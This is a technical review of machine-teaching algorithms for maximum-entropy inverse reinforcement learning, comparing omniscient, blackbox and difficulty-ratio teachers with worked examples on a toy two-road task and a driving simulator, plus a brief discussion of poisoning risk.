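Kamalaruban and colleagues give no numerical example, so this one puts plausible values into their formulas. With a discount factor of 0.9, eight features, a largest reward of 10 (the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in their driving simulator) and a tolerance of 1, the learner's weights must come within 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ of the target. If the learner starts at a distance of 10 and each round cuts the remaining distance by a tenth, this takes about 224 demonstrations.

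Needing 224 demonstrations is reasonable, and the number isn't very sensitive to the starting point. A learner that began ten times as far away would need only 22 more. A discount factor of 0.99 would make the permitted distance 100,000 times smaller but add only 109 demonstrations. However, if each round removed a hundredth of the distance instead of a tenth, the count would rise to about 2,350.

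The condition on the error is much harder to meet. Lemma 1 requires

Δ_max = ε′² · β² / ( 4 · η_max · [4(1 − β) · z + 1] )

where η_max is the largest step size and z is the radius of the learner's ball. With a step size of 1 and a radius of 10, the permitted error per round is about 8 × 10⁻²³. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 to about 10⁻¹⁶, so rounding alone could violate the condition. No set of real driving demonstrations would meet it.

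Much of this strictness comes from how the proof combines its inequalities. In Lemma 1, Kamalaruban and colleagues square the distance, bound the terms separately and then take a square root. Applying the triangle inequality directly to the equation for λ_{t+1} − λ* bounds the total error by η_max · Δ_max / β, so the error per round can be as large as ε′β / (2η_max), which is proportional to ε′ rather than ε′².

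Lemma 2 can be tightened in a similar way. Its proof measures the distance between two policies in a state by adding up the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Two inequalities apply to this distance. Its square is at most twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, and the divergence is at most the change in soft values times the same distance. Kamalaruban and colleagues replace the distance in the second inequality with 1. As they define it, it can be as large as 2, and correcting this would halve ε′ and add about seven demonstrations. But there is no need to replace it at all. Keeping the distance on both sides and cancelling it once gives a bound without a square root:

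|V(π_λ) − V(π_λ′)| ≤ 4m · R_max · ‖λ − λ′‖ / (1 − γ)³

| Quantity | Formulas as published | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted distance from the target weights | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Demonstrations needed | 224 | 145 |
| Permitted error per round | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The theorem is therefore stronger than its published constants suggest, but an error of two ten-millionths per round is still far smaller than a teacher can expect to achieve with whole demonstrations.

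Both versions also require more accurate weights than good behaviour does. In the two-road example, where only one action counts and the discount factor is effectively zero, Lemma 2 guarantees that the value changes by at most 0.01 only if the weights move by less than about three millionths. But the weights of a learner at the target (−1, −2) can move by about 0.07 in any direction before its expected reward changes by that much.

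### Whether a suitable demonstration exists

The theorem depends mainly on the richness assumption. If every round removes a fixed fraction of the distance, a logarithmic rate follows in a few lines, so the main thing to establish is whether an environment offers demonstrations that achieve this.

Nobody can tell this by inspecting the environment before teaching starts. The features that the learner expects depend on its current weights, which depend on all the earlier lessons, and β and Δ_max are the worst values over the whole course. An omniscient teacher could calculate β and Δ_max by simulating the course in advance, but the simulation would also show whether the learner reaches the target, so the teacher would not need the theorem.

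The two-road example fails the condition in the first round, when the greedy teacher's lesson at B moves the learner from (0, 0) to (0, −0.5). A quarter of the way to the target of (−1, −2) is (−0.25, −0.5), so the lesson covers a quarter of the distance with an error of 0.25 in the grass weight. Even the sharper bound on the final error is then 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, and no other way of splitting the step gives a lower bound. The greedy teacher still brings this learner within 0.13 of the target in ten lessons.

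Teaching works here because later lessons at A correct the grass weight. The proof can't rely on such corrections because it has to cover the worst case, in which every round's error points the same way. A teacher can zigzag to the target without a demonstration that points straight at it, so richness is sufficient for fast teaching but not necessary.

A different problem appears near the target. At (−1, −2) the learner still has a 12% chance of hitting the pedestrian from B, so with a step size of 1, another clear road from B moves the pedestrian weight by 0.12. A clear road from A moves the grass weight by 0.27, and the imperfect drives that this teacher sometimes produces would move the weights by 0.73 or 0.88. Every available demonstration therefore moves the learner, the error per round can't be less than 0.12, and the sharper condition cannot hold for a permitted distance below about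 0.24.

Smaller steps let the learner get closer to the target but require more lessons. With a step size of 1, the teacher needs ten lessons to bring the learner within a distance of 0.13. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about 110 lessons to come within 0.015, and with a step size of 0.01, about 1,110 lessons to come within 0.0015. Ten times the accuracy takes roughly ten times as many lessons, so if the step size stays fixed throughout teaching, the number of lessons needed to come within ε grows like 1/ε.

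The logarithmic rate returns if the learner's steps shrink during teaching. If the learner divides its step size by ten whenever the teacher runs out of useful lessons, each further decimal place takes at most about ten more lessons. The theorem allows this because it only requires each step to cover a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. But an omniscient teacher knows the learner's step sizes without controlling them, and a learner that shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule may do so too early or too late.

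Showing several demonstrations in one lesson would also help. If the teacher in the two-road example showed 73 clear drives and 27 drives over grass from A, and the learner averaged their features, a learner at the target would stay almost exactly there. In their experiments, Yengera and colleagues give the learner all the demonstrations that start from the chosen state, and the learner averages them. The drawback is that one lesson can then use many demonstrations.

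### A target that moves away

The learnability assumption fails if the teacher's reward depends on something the learner's features cannot represent, and then no sequence of demonstrations will make the learner match the teacher. Kamalaruban and colleagues built such a case in their driving simulator. Driving in the lane for high-occupancy vehicles earns a reward of 1, but brings a penalty of 5 when police are present. The value of the lane therefore depends on a combination of two features. A learner whose reward was a weighted sum of features made no progress with either of the two teachers they tried, while a learner that could also use the square of its weighted sum did learn the task.

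Even when the features are adequate, the target weights needed to match an optimal teacher grow as the tolerance ε shrinks. The theorem treats the starting distance and β as constants, but both change with ε.

In the two-road example, a teacher that drives perfectly shows only clear roads. With this teacher and a step size of 1, the learner needs about 135 lessons to reach the target for a tolerance of 0.1 (2.4 times the true weights) and about 11,000 for a tolerance of 0.01 (4.65 times the true weights).

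A sensible teacher would stop much earlier, once the value gap itself was small enough, but it still could not achieve a logarithmic rate. Each clear road changes the relevant weight by p, the learner's current chance of a mistake. That lowers p by roughly p², so after n lessons from the same start, p is about 1/n. These are the fewest lessons any teacher could use, whatever it knew about the learner:

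| Tolerance on the value gap | Fewest possible lessons | Equal numbers of lessons at A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 30 |
| 0.01 | about 290 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | about 2,900 | about 3,000 |

These numbers grow like 1/ε. This is consistent with the theorem, because the number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/β, and the fraction β falls towards zero as the target moves away. But the number of rounds for this task is of order log(1/ε) only if the step sizes also grow, which would let the learner keep moving after it has almost stopped making mistakes.

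The remaining assumption is that the teacher knows the target weights. This is easier to accept because the teacher can work them out before teaching begins. However, if it estimates them from its own driving, the number of drives it needs grows as 1/ε².

### What the theorem is good for

The theorem identifies what the teacher should monitor, though it can't predict how many demonstrations a task will take. In each round, an omniscient teacher can calculate how much of the best available step points toward the target and how much points sideways. If the part toward the target is small, progress will be slow. If every available step has a large sideways part, the teacher should expect the learner to zigzag or to stop at some distance from the target. The theorem also distinguishes a failure of teaching, which calls for other start states, from a failure of representation, which calls for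 better features.

The experiments with a linear reward broadly agree with the theory. Kamalaruban and colleagues used 40 lanes of road covering eight kinds of task, and first trained the learner on four of these so that it could already avoid cars and stones. It still had to learn about grass, pedestrians and the restricted lane. Averaged over ten runs, the omniscient teacher brought the learner's weights towards the target faster than random demonstrations did. Getting the weights close to the target guarantees good behaviour eventually, but it isn't the fastest way to improve behaviour on every task. On the restricted lane, the blackbox teacher, which chooses lessons by expected reward, reduced the value gap faster than the omniscient teacher did.

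### The comparison with random demonstrations

A logarithmic rate is an advantage only if learning from random demonstrations is slower. Kamalaruban and colleagues say that their teacher can be drastically faster than a random one in practice. They cite Liu and colleagues for the exponential improvement, whose work covered regression and classification.

However, none of Liu and colleagues' theorems gives a lower bound on the number of examples a random teacher needs. The 2018 workshop paper's figure of order 1/ε² for random demonstrations in IRL is an upper bound, so the learner may need far fewer.

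There is some reason to expect the learner to cope without a teacher. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that, with a linear reward, choosing the weights by maximum likelihood is a concave problem. The learner therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, and noisy steps are enough if they point uphill on average.

Lower limits do exist for IRL, but for other problems. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner needs a number of samples of at least order

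(H³SA / ε²) · ( log(1/δ) + S )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The factor 1/ε² looks like the missing half of the comparison. But their learner has to estimate the entire set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, and it gets its data from a generative model, a simulator that it can query. The maximum-entropy learner already knows how the environment works and needs only one set of weights that leads to good driving.

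*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a lower bound of order n log n on the number of samples needed in an environment with n states. The bound applies when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from observed trajectories, but the learner in this theory doesn't have to estimate them. It also describes how the number of samples grows with the size of the environment, so it doesn't settle how random teaching slows down as the tolerance shrinks. Neither paper establishes an exponential advantage for the omniscient teacher over random demonstrations.

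In the two-road example, the answer seems to depend on how the teacher drives. If it drives perfectly, the last column of the table above approximates the result for a random teacher, which gives about half its lessons at each start. The best possible teacher needs about 3% fewer lessons. The difference would be much larger if most start states had nothing left to teach. If only one start in twenty were useful, a random teacher would need about twenty times as many lessons as the best one. That factor would not grow as the tolerance shrank, so the saving isn't exponential.

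If the teacher instead follows the soft policy of the target weights, random demonstrations are noisy, and selection has a much bigger effect. The learner has to estimate from a random sample that this teacher drives over grass 27% of the time at A. The typical error of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so even a learner that used its data as efficiently as possible would need about 50,000 random lessons at A to get the grass weight within about 0.01 of its target. A teacher that selects clear roads can bring both weights within 0.01 in about 220 lessons if the learner has a step size of 0.05. If the steps shrink at the right times, the number of lessons needed to get within ε of the target grows as log(1/ε) with selection and as 1/ε² with random lessons, which is an exponential improvement.

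The strongest argument for the exponential claim applies to a teacher whose behaviour is random. The teacher in Kamalaruban and colleagues' paper is optimal, and random demonstrations from it are noisy only where the environment is noisy. Their experiments show a clear speed-up over random teaching, but a constant-factor improvement could explain this as well as an exponential one, because the learner had already mastered half the kinds of task and the random teacher kept returning to them.

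### Poisoned demonstrations

Kamalaruban and colleagues warn that if a helpful teacher can quickly steer the maximum-entropy learner to chosen weights, an attacker could do the same with harmful ones. They describe the learner as brittle against such poisoning and call for a more robust version.

The warning doesn't depend on the exact rate. An attacker is in some ways less restricted than a teacher, since it can fabricate trajectories instead of producing them with a good policy. The update also helps the attacker, because demonstrations that the learner expects less move it further. After the ten greedy lessons on the two roads, eight of them at B, the learner hits the pedestrian from B only 11% of the time. One demonstration of driving into the pedestrian raises the pedestrian weight from −2.05 to −1.16, which undoes about five of the eight lessons. After three such demonstrations, the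 learner hits the pedestrian 55% of the time.

A cautious learner could take smaller steps or ignore demonstrations that differ too much from its predictions. Either precaution would also slow learning from an honest teacher, whose most useful demonstrations are often the ones that differ most from those predictions.

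## A teacher that does not know the update rule

The omniscient teacher needs to know the learner's reward weights, reward features, step size and update rule, none of which a driving instructor knows about her pupil. The blackbox teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues doesn't need this information. It knows the environment and the true reward function, from which it computes its own optimal policy, and it estimates the learner's policy by watching the learner drive. It also doesn't need target weights, so it avoids the problem of a target that moves further away as the tolerance shrinks.

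### What "blackbox" first meant

The term "black-box" comes from work on regression and classification. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes teaching a completely unknown learner as the ultimate problem and solves an easier one. The teacher can't see the learner's weights and represents examples with different features from the learner's, but it knows which error measure the learner minimises and how the learner updates. It can also work out the step size by asking some extra questions.

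This teacher finds out about the learner by sending it a few examples as an exam. For each example, the learner returns a numerical prediction, a confidence score or only a class label. The teacher uses these answers to build a "virtual learner", a model in the teacher's own features that gives the same answers as the real learner. The teacher then applies the omniscient rule to the virtual learner.

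The number of questions depends on the kind of answer. A virtual learner with d weights takes d questions if the answers are predictions or confidence scores, because each answer supplies one linear equation. If the answers are only class labels, which supply much less information, the number of questions grows roughly as d². The teacher must then also know the length of the learner's weight vector, since doubling all the weights changes no label.

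Liu and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten sevens and nines, giving the teacher and the learner different sets of 24 features. A teacher that received only labels did about as well as the omniscient teacher. It was slightly ahead at first and fell behind later because of errors in its estimate. The comparison does not count the rounds spent on exams.

The teacher in Kamalaruban and colleagues' work doesn't know the learner's update rule, so it can't use a virtual learner to predict a lesson's effect. It has to choose lessons based on the learner's current behaviour. But it does know the true reward function, which it can use to judge how serious each of the learner's mistakes is.

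### Choosing the largest gap

The algorithm, BBoxTeacher, has two settings, B and k. Every B rounds, the teacher asks the learner for k trajectories from each start state. From these test drives it estimates ρ̂(s′, a′), the discounted frequency with which the learner visits state s′ and takes action a′ there after starting from s. It then picks the start state s and the demonstration ξ that maximise

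| Σ ( ρ̂(s′, a′) − ρ_ξ(s′, a′) ) · R(s′, a′) |

where ρ_ξ is the same frequency for the demonstration, R is the true reward and the sum runs over all states and actions. Up to a constant factor, this is the difference between the true reward that the learner can expect from s and the reward that the teacher collects in the demonstration. The teacher therefore demonstrates the drive on which the learner falls furthest short.

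The rule is a simplified version of the omniscient one. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the learner's own features, with weights w*. The difference in reward is then the dot product of w* with the difference in features. For a maximum-entropy learner, the difference in features is also d = μ(ξ) − μ(π_t, s), the direction of the learner's next step. As Yengera and colleagues point out, the teacher is therefore maximising

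|⟨w*, d⟩|

which is the length of w* times the size of the learner's gradient along w*. The omniscient rule contains a similar dot product, ⟨λ* − λ_t, d⟩. The blackbox teacher replaces λ* − λ_t, the direction from the learner's weights to the target, with the true reward weights.

If the learner starts at zero and the target is a multiple of w*, the two directions are the same in the first round. After that, the omniscient teacher's direction turns towards the weights that are still wrong, while w* does not change. The blackbox teacher still responds to progress, but only through d. Once the learner avoids pedestrians, its drives past them resemble the teacher's, so the difference in reward disappears.

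The blackbox teacher also drops the term for the squared length of the step because it can't calculate this term without knowing the step size. The omniscient teacher uses the term to avoid overshooting.

Yengera and colleagues object that the rule still depends on the gradient of a linear maximum-entropy learner, although it is meant for learners whose workings are unknown. This is a fair criticism of the rule's justification. But a teacher can calculate a difference in reward for any learner it can watch, even one that has no reward function. It just has no reason to think that the largest difference marks the best lesson unless the learner is a linear maximum-entropy one.

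### The rule on the two roads

We assume that the teacher in the two-road example drives perfectly, as Kamalaruban and colleagues' teacher does, so it shows only clear roads. We also assume for now that it sees the learner's policy exactly. The learner at (0, 0) drives onto the grass half the time from A, for an average loss of 0.5, and hits the pedestrian half the time from B, for an average loss of 1.0. The teacher therefore starts with B.

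| Round | Gap at A | Gap at B | Choice | Value gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | B | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | B | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.59 | B | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.47 | A | 0.43 |

The omniscient teacher, aiming at (−1, −2), also gave its first two lessons at B but switched to A in the third round. The blackbox teacher stayed at B for one more lesson because the learner still lost more there. Switching to A in the third round would have been slightly better, leaving a value gap of 0.482 instead of 0.487. The size of a gap shows how much the learner has to gain, but without the update rule the teacher can't tell how much of that gap one lesson would close.

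The absolute value in the rule is harmless here because a learner can't do better than a perfect teacher. It causes problems if the teacher sometimes makes mistakes and can choose which of its drives to show. After the first lesson at B, the learner expects a reward of −0.76 from that start. A clear road differs from this by 0.76 and a collision with the pedestrian by 1.24, so the rule would select the collision. Even with a perfect teacher, the rule can favour an unlucky drive if the environment is random. Maximising the teacher's reward minus the learner's, without the absolute value, would avoid this.

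Real test drives give only a rough estimate of the learner's policy. With five drives from each start, the learner might take the clear road four times at B and the grass four times at A. In the first round, the teacher would choose A about 17% of the time because of chance results like these. Rare mistakes are easier to miss. If a learner hits a pedestrian on one drive in ten, five test drives will show no collision 59% of the time.

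The estimate also goes out of date between tests. When each start state allows only one demonstration, the teacher's calculation doesn't change until the next test, so the teacher gives the same lesson B times in a row. With B = 5, it would give the first five lessons on the two roads at B and leave a value gap of 0.42. A teacher that looked at the learner in every round would reduce the gap to 0.39.

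### The driving simulator

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested their teachers in a small driving simulator, which later studies also used. They call each strip of road, two cells wide and ten cells long, a lane. The car is the only thing on the road that moves, and it has to get from the bottom left to the top. At each step it moves forward one cell, and the driver can steer left, go straight or steer right. Steering left from the left side, or right from the right side, puts the car on either side with equal probability.

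There are nine types of lane:

| Type | What is on the road |
|---|---|
| T0 | Almost no traffic |
| T1 | Heavy traffic, with a 25% chance of meeting a car |
| T2 | Stones on the right side |
| T3 | Cars and stones |
| T4 | Grass on the right side |
| T5 | Cars and grass |
| T6 | Grass and pedestrians |
| T7 | A restricted lane for high-occupancy vehicles (HOV) |
| T8 | A restricted lane, with police |

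Eight features, each either present or absent, describe a cell. Six record what is in the cell, and two record whether a car or a pedestrian is in the cell directly ahead. In the linear version, the true reward is the sum of these weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Stone | −1 |
| Grass | −0.5 |
| Car | −5 |
| Pedestrian | −10 |
| Restricted lane | −1 |
| Police | 0 |
| Car directly ahead | −2 |
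| Pedestrian directly ahead | −5 |

The linear version uses types T0 to T7. Kamalaruban and colleagues randomly generated five lanes of each type, for a total of 40 lanes, 40 start states and 800 cells. Drivers in this version should always stay out of the restricted lane.

The simulator is useful for comparing teachers because each type of lane tests a recognisable skill. It is also very simple. Each row has two cells to choose from and the learner knows the environment, so it has almost nothing to work out except the reward. A perfect driver never needs the steering moves that have random results, so each start state has a single demonstration, and the teacher chooses a lesson by choosing one of 40 lanes.

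### The three teachers compared

In the linear experiment, the learner already knew T0 to T3 and still had to learn about grass, pedestrians and the restricted lane. The blackbox teacher used B = 5 and k = 5, so it needed 200 test drives for every five lessons. The count of demonstrations does not include these drives.

The blackbox teacher came second to the omniscient one in bringing the learner's weights towards the target. It was much faster than random demonstrations, although it didn't know the target weights and wasn't designed to reach them. This fits the algebra above, since the teacher's rule favours large steps along the true reward weights.

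The researchers plotted the value gap separately for T4, the lanes with grass, and T7, the restricted lanes. The blackbox teacher outperformed the omniscient one on T7. They attribute this to the blackbox teacher picking the tasks on which the learner loses the most reward. The omniscient teacher minimises a distance between weights, which treats equal errors in any two weights the same, even if they affect the learner's driving very differently.

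These results are plotted as curves, and the text calls the speed-up over random teaching significant or drastic but gives no ratio. Part of the advantage comes from how the lanes are distributed. Only one lane in eight has a restricted lane, so a random teacher gives about an eighth of its lessons there, while three in eight have grass. The 2018 workshop paper by Kamalaruban and colleagues, which compared only the omniscient and random teachers, found a larger gap between them on T7 than on T4. The researchers concluded that a teacher's help matters more for skills the learner rarely gets to practise.

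Kamalaruban and colleagues also recorded which lanes the blackbox teacher chose over 200 rounds, for learners first trained on T0 alone, on T0 to T3, or on T0 to T5. The teacher concentrated on skills the learner lacked. With the learner that knew T0 to T3, for example, it mostly chose lanes with grass, pedestrians or a restricted lane. This order came entirely from the differences in reward, since nobody had programmed a syllabus or labelled the lanes by skill. The choices also came in blocks of five, as expected from the rule when the teacher tests the learner every five rounds.

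When the learner already knew T0 to T5, the omniscient teacher in the workshop paper first gave lessons only on the restricted lane and added pedestrians later. The researchers' explanation is that restricted cells made up half the cells in T7, while pedestrians occupied only a tenth of those in T6. The blackbox rule could reverse this order, because it multiplies how often a mistake happens by the reward lost each time. A learner that ignored both features would lose about 0.5 per cell to the restricted lane and about 1 per cell to pedestrians.

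### Stuck on a task the learner cannot learn

The blackbox teacher performed worse than random teaching in one experiment, where the restricted lane gives a reward of 1 without police and −5 with police. Kamalaruban and colleagues used five lanes each of T0, T1, T2, T4 and T8, and first trained the learner on T0, T1 and T2. Only the grass in T4 and the police in T8 remained to be taught.

The linear learner made no progress on T8 with either teacher, and its final value gap over all the lanes was larger under the blackbox teacher than under the random one. The gap was always largest on T8, so the blackbox teacher kept demonstrating T8 to a learner that could not improve on it. The random teacher also wasted its lessons on T8, but these were only about a fifth of its total.

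The linear learner fails because it adds up separate weights for the restricted lane and for police. It needs to assign 1 to the restricted lane alone, 0 to police alone and −5 to the two together, but the first two values add up to 1. Where police are present on both sides of the road, their weight applies to both and cancels out when the learner compares them. Its preference for the restricted lane is then the same as it would be without police.

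Two more starts in the two-road example, C and D, reproduce the trap. From each, the driver chooses between a restricted lane and a clear road. The restricted lane earns 3 at C but loses 3 at D, where police watch both options. A linear learner takes the restricted lane with the same probability p from both starts, so the gap is 3(1 − p) at C and 3p at D. The two gaps add up to 3, so at least one of them is always 1.5 or more.

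The value gap starts at 0.5 for start A and 1.0 for start B, so the blackbox teacher never gives a lesson at either. It goes back and forth between C and D, raising the weight on the restricted lane with one lesson and lowering it with another. The value gap over the four starts stays at 1.13 forever. A teacher that gives ten lessons at each start reduces it to 0.82, close to this learner's minimum of 0.75.

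An omniscient teacher would avoid this trap. Its target would have a weight of zero on the restricted lane, since no other value makes the learner drive better at C and D together. A lesson at either start would move the learner away from that target. Kamalaruban and colleagues did not include the omniscient teacher in this experiment, so there is no direct evidence of how it would handle T8.

The non-linear learner, which did master the task, models reward as one weighted sum of the features plus the square of another. This allows an exact solution, for example with weights of 0 for the restricted lane and −9 for police in the first sum, and 1 and −3 in the squared sum. The restricted lane alone is then worth 0 + 1² = 1, police alone are worth −9 + (−3)² = 0, and the two together are worth −9 + (1 − 3)² = −5.

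With this learner, the blackbox teacher reduced the value gap much faster than the random teacher. The selection rule was the same as before, but lessons on T8 now worked, so the gap there could shrink enough for the teacher to move on to other lanes.

A better reward function solves the problem only if somebody knows that the old one is inadequate, and a blackbox teacher can't inspect the learner's features. But its tests cover every start state, so it could check whether the value gap over all of them has fallen since the last test, and try other lanes if it hasn't. BBoxTeacher does not include this check. Checking only the lane it has just taught would not be enough, because in the example with four starts, a lesson at C reduces the gap at C but increases the gap at D by the same amount.

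### What can be proved about the rule

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove no convergence result for the blackbox teacher, which Yengera and colleagues consider one of the teacher's weaknesses. The proof for the omniscient teacher doesn't apply because it requires steps that point almost directly at the target. The blackbox rule uses only the component of the step along w* and doesn't limit the rest.

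A weaker guarantee does follow when the true reward is a weighted sum of the learner's features. Suppose that a maximum-entropy learner starts at zero and takes steps of fixed size η, with no projection. Suppose also that the environment is deterministic, and that the teacher drives perfectly and sees the learner's policy exactly. If G_t is the gap that the teacher chooses in round t, the lesson raises the dot product of w* and the learner's weights by η · G_t. After T rounds,

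η · (G_1 + … + G_T) = ⟨w*, λ_{T+1}⟩ ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖λ_{T+1}‖

The learner's weights can't grow quickly enough to keep the gaps large. Its soft policy maximises its own estimate of the reward plus discounted entropy, so by that estimate the demonstration can beat the learner's expected drive by at most log n / (1 − γ), the limit on the entropy with n actions. It follows that each round adds at most

2η · log n / (1 − γ) + η² · D²

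to the squared length of the weights, where D is the greatest possible length of d. The length of the weights then grows no faster than √T, and the average gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The largest gap must therefore fall below ε within a number of lessons of order 1/ε². The teacher can see when this happens and stop, because the value gap is an average over start states and can't exceed the largest one.

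The bound does not apply to T8, where the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the linear learner's features. It is also much weaker than the omniscient teacher's logarithmic rate, though it holds without the richness assumption. The same argument bounds the average value gap under random demonstrations from a perfect driver, so the bound is no reason to expect the blackbox teacher to teach faster than a random one.

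## Choosing what is easy for the teacher and hard for the learner

The blackbox teacher ranks demonstrations by the reward that the learner loses, so someone must first specify the true reward function. Yengera and colleagues propose a rule that compares only the teacher's and the learner's policies. The teacher shows a demonstration that is much more probable under its own policy than under the learner's. It needs neither the true reward function nor the learner's update rule.

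### Two scores and their ratio

The rule uses a difficulty score, which is one divided by the probability that a policy takes the actions in a demonstration:

Ψ_π(ξ) = 1 / Π_τ π(a_τ | s_τ)

A demonstration is difficult for a policy that would rarely produce it. In the two-road example, an untrained learner takes the clear road from B half the time, so demonstrating that road has a difficulty of 2 for the learner. A teacher that follows the soft policy of the target weights takes the same road 88% of the time, so the difficulty for the teacher is 1.14.

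In each round, the teacher picks the demonstration that maximises the learner's score divided by its own:

Ψ_L(ξ) / Ψ_E(ξ)

This ratio is the probability of the demonstrated actions under the teacher's policy divided by their probability under the learner's. The environment doesn't affect the ratio, since both drivers face the same chances of a car or a pedestrian appearing. The difficulty score is inversely proportional to the likelihood of the trajectory, although Zayanov and colleagues, who later adopted the rule under the name "difficulty score ratio", describe it as proportional.

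Yengera and colleagues also tested versions of the rule that use only one of the scores. The two roads show how each version can fail. A teacher that picks the demonstration easiest for itself would show the clear road from B in every round, because its own policy never changes, and the learner would never learn about grass. A teacher that picks the demonstration hardest for the learner could show a drive that hits the pedestrian. After one clear road from B, this drive is the least likely under the learner's policy, with a probability of 38%, and the soft teacher occasionally produces it. Showing it would raise the pedestrian weight from −0.5 to 0.12.

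The ratio avoids both errors. At that point the collision has a ratio of only 0.32, because the teacher itself hits the pedestrian just 12% of the time. These are the first four rounds on the two roads, with a step size of 1 as before:

| Round | Ratio for the clear road from A | Ratio for the clear road from B | Choice | Value gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.76 | B | 0.37 |
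| 2 | 1.46 | 1.42 | A | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | B | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.25 | B | 0.17 |

The omniscient teacher gives its lessons in the order B, B, A, B. The ratio rule switches to A one round earlier, so the value gap after the second round is slightly larger (0.31 instead of 0.29). After the third round, both teachers have given the same lessons and the learner is in the same place with either one.

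The stakes affect the ratio rule only indirectly, through the teacher's behavior. The soft teacher avoids pedestrians more consistently than grass, so the rule starts with B. A perfect teacher avoids both every time, so its score is 1 for every demonstration. The ratio then reduces to the learner's score, and the rule favors neither road at the start. This makes little difference on the two roads. A perfect teacher that alternates between A and B leaves a value gap of 0.44 after four lessons, compared with 0.43 for the blackbox teacher. The loss would be larger in a task with one catastrophic mistake among many trivial ones.

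### The link to the learner's gradient

The rule ignores the learner's update, so it is not obvious why it should choose useful lessons. Yengera and colleagues explain this with a lemma that connects the ratio to the learner's next step. The lemma applies when a maximum-entropy learner's reward is a weighted sum of features, the environment has deterministic transitions, and the teacher follows the soft policy of the target weights λ*.

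Under a soft policy, the log-probability of an action is Q minus V. If transitions are deterministic, the values of successive states cancel along the demonstration, as they did in the derivation of the learner's gradient. What remains, for a demonstration ξ from start state s, is

log π_λ(ξ) = ⟨λ, μ(ξ)⟩ − V_λ(s)

which is the demonstration's total reward under the weights λ, minus the soft value of the start state. (This is exact for finite episodes without discounting. With discounting, each action's log-probability has to be multiplied by γ^τ, as in the discounted likelihood that Gleave and Toyer use.) Writing this once for the teacher and once for the learner, and subtracting, gives the logarithm of the ratio:

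log( Ψ_L(ξ) / Ψ_E(ξ) ) = ⟨λ* − λ_t, μ(ξ)⟩ + V_{λ_t}(s) − V_{λ*}(s)

The useful term in the omniscient rule is ⟨λ* − λ_t, d⟩, where d is the features shown minus the features expected. It measures how far the learner's step goes towards the target. This term and the logarithm of the ratio both contain ⟨λ* − λ_t, μ(ξ)⟩, the only part that depends on which trajectory the teacher shows from a given start. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio therefore measures how well the learner's gradient points at the target, so a teacher can find the right direction by comparing two policies, without seeing the weights.

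The lemma implies that, for a given start, a demonstration makes more progress if it is harder for the learner or easier for the teacher, and the two effects are equally strong on a logarithmic scale.

The formula above can mislead when transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which an agent can take a safe path to its goal or a shortcut that works half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. A model that assigns probabilities by total reward, as the formula does, can treat the shortcut's success as something the agent can choose for a small penalty. In a random environment, a teacher should therefore calculate difficulty from the action probabilities, so that lucky outcomes aren't counted as the agent's choices. This gives a sensible score, but the cancellation and the lemma no longer hold.

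### A constant that depends on the start

The lemma's constant is the same for all demonstrations only if they begin in the same state. Gleave and Toyer assume a fixed start state in their version of the formula, but an interactive teacher's main decision is which start state to use.

The size of the effect can be worked out, although the following calculation is not in the paper. If the learner computes its expected features separately for each start state, the terms can be rearranged to give

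log( Ψ_L(ξ) / Ψ_E(ξ) ) = ⟨λ* − λ_t, d⟩ − K(s)

Here K(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's policy from the teacher's, for drives that begin at s. It is zero if the two behave identically from there and positive otherwise. On the two roads, it is large enough to change the choice:

| Round and lesson | Progress towards target, ⟨λ* − λ_t, d⟩ | K(s) | Logarithm of ratio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
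| 1, clear road from A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| 1, clear road from B | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.76 |
| 2, clear road from A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| 2, clear road from B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.42 |

In the second round, the lesson at B makes more progress, but K(s) is also larger there, and the ratio favours A. The rule is biased against start states where the learner's behaviour is furthest from the teacher's.

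Yengera and colleagues use a different learner in their theory, whose expected features are averaged over all start states, but their experiments compute the expectations separately for each start. Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because the soft values in the ratio are still computed for a particular start. In the first round, an averaging learner would expect a quarter of a stretch of grass and a quarter of a pedestrian whichever clear road it saw, so both demonstrations would change the learner in exactly the same way. The ratio would still be 1.76 for B and 1.46 for A.

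The bias is useful because it goes in only one direction. K(s) is never negative, so the logarithm of the ratio can only underestimate a lesson's progress for the learner that computes its expectations per start. Any demonstration with a ratio above 1 is therefore certain to point at least partly towards the target. The soft teacher has such a demonstration whenever the two policies behave differently from some start, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if they differ, each must be larger than the other for some demonstration.

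### What the guarantees cover

Yengera and colleagues prove that their teacher needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, the same rate that Kamalaruban and colleagues proved for the omniscient teacher. They call the technical conditions "mild". The theory assumes deterministic transitions and a linear reward, so it doesn't cover the non-linear rewards in their own experiments. It also needs a richness condition, which is the main difficulty.

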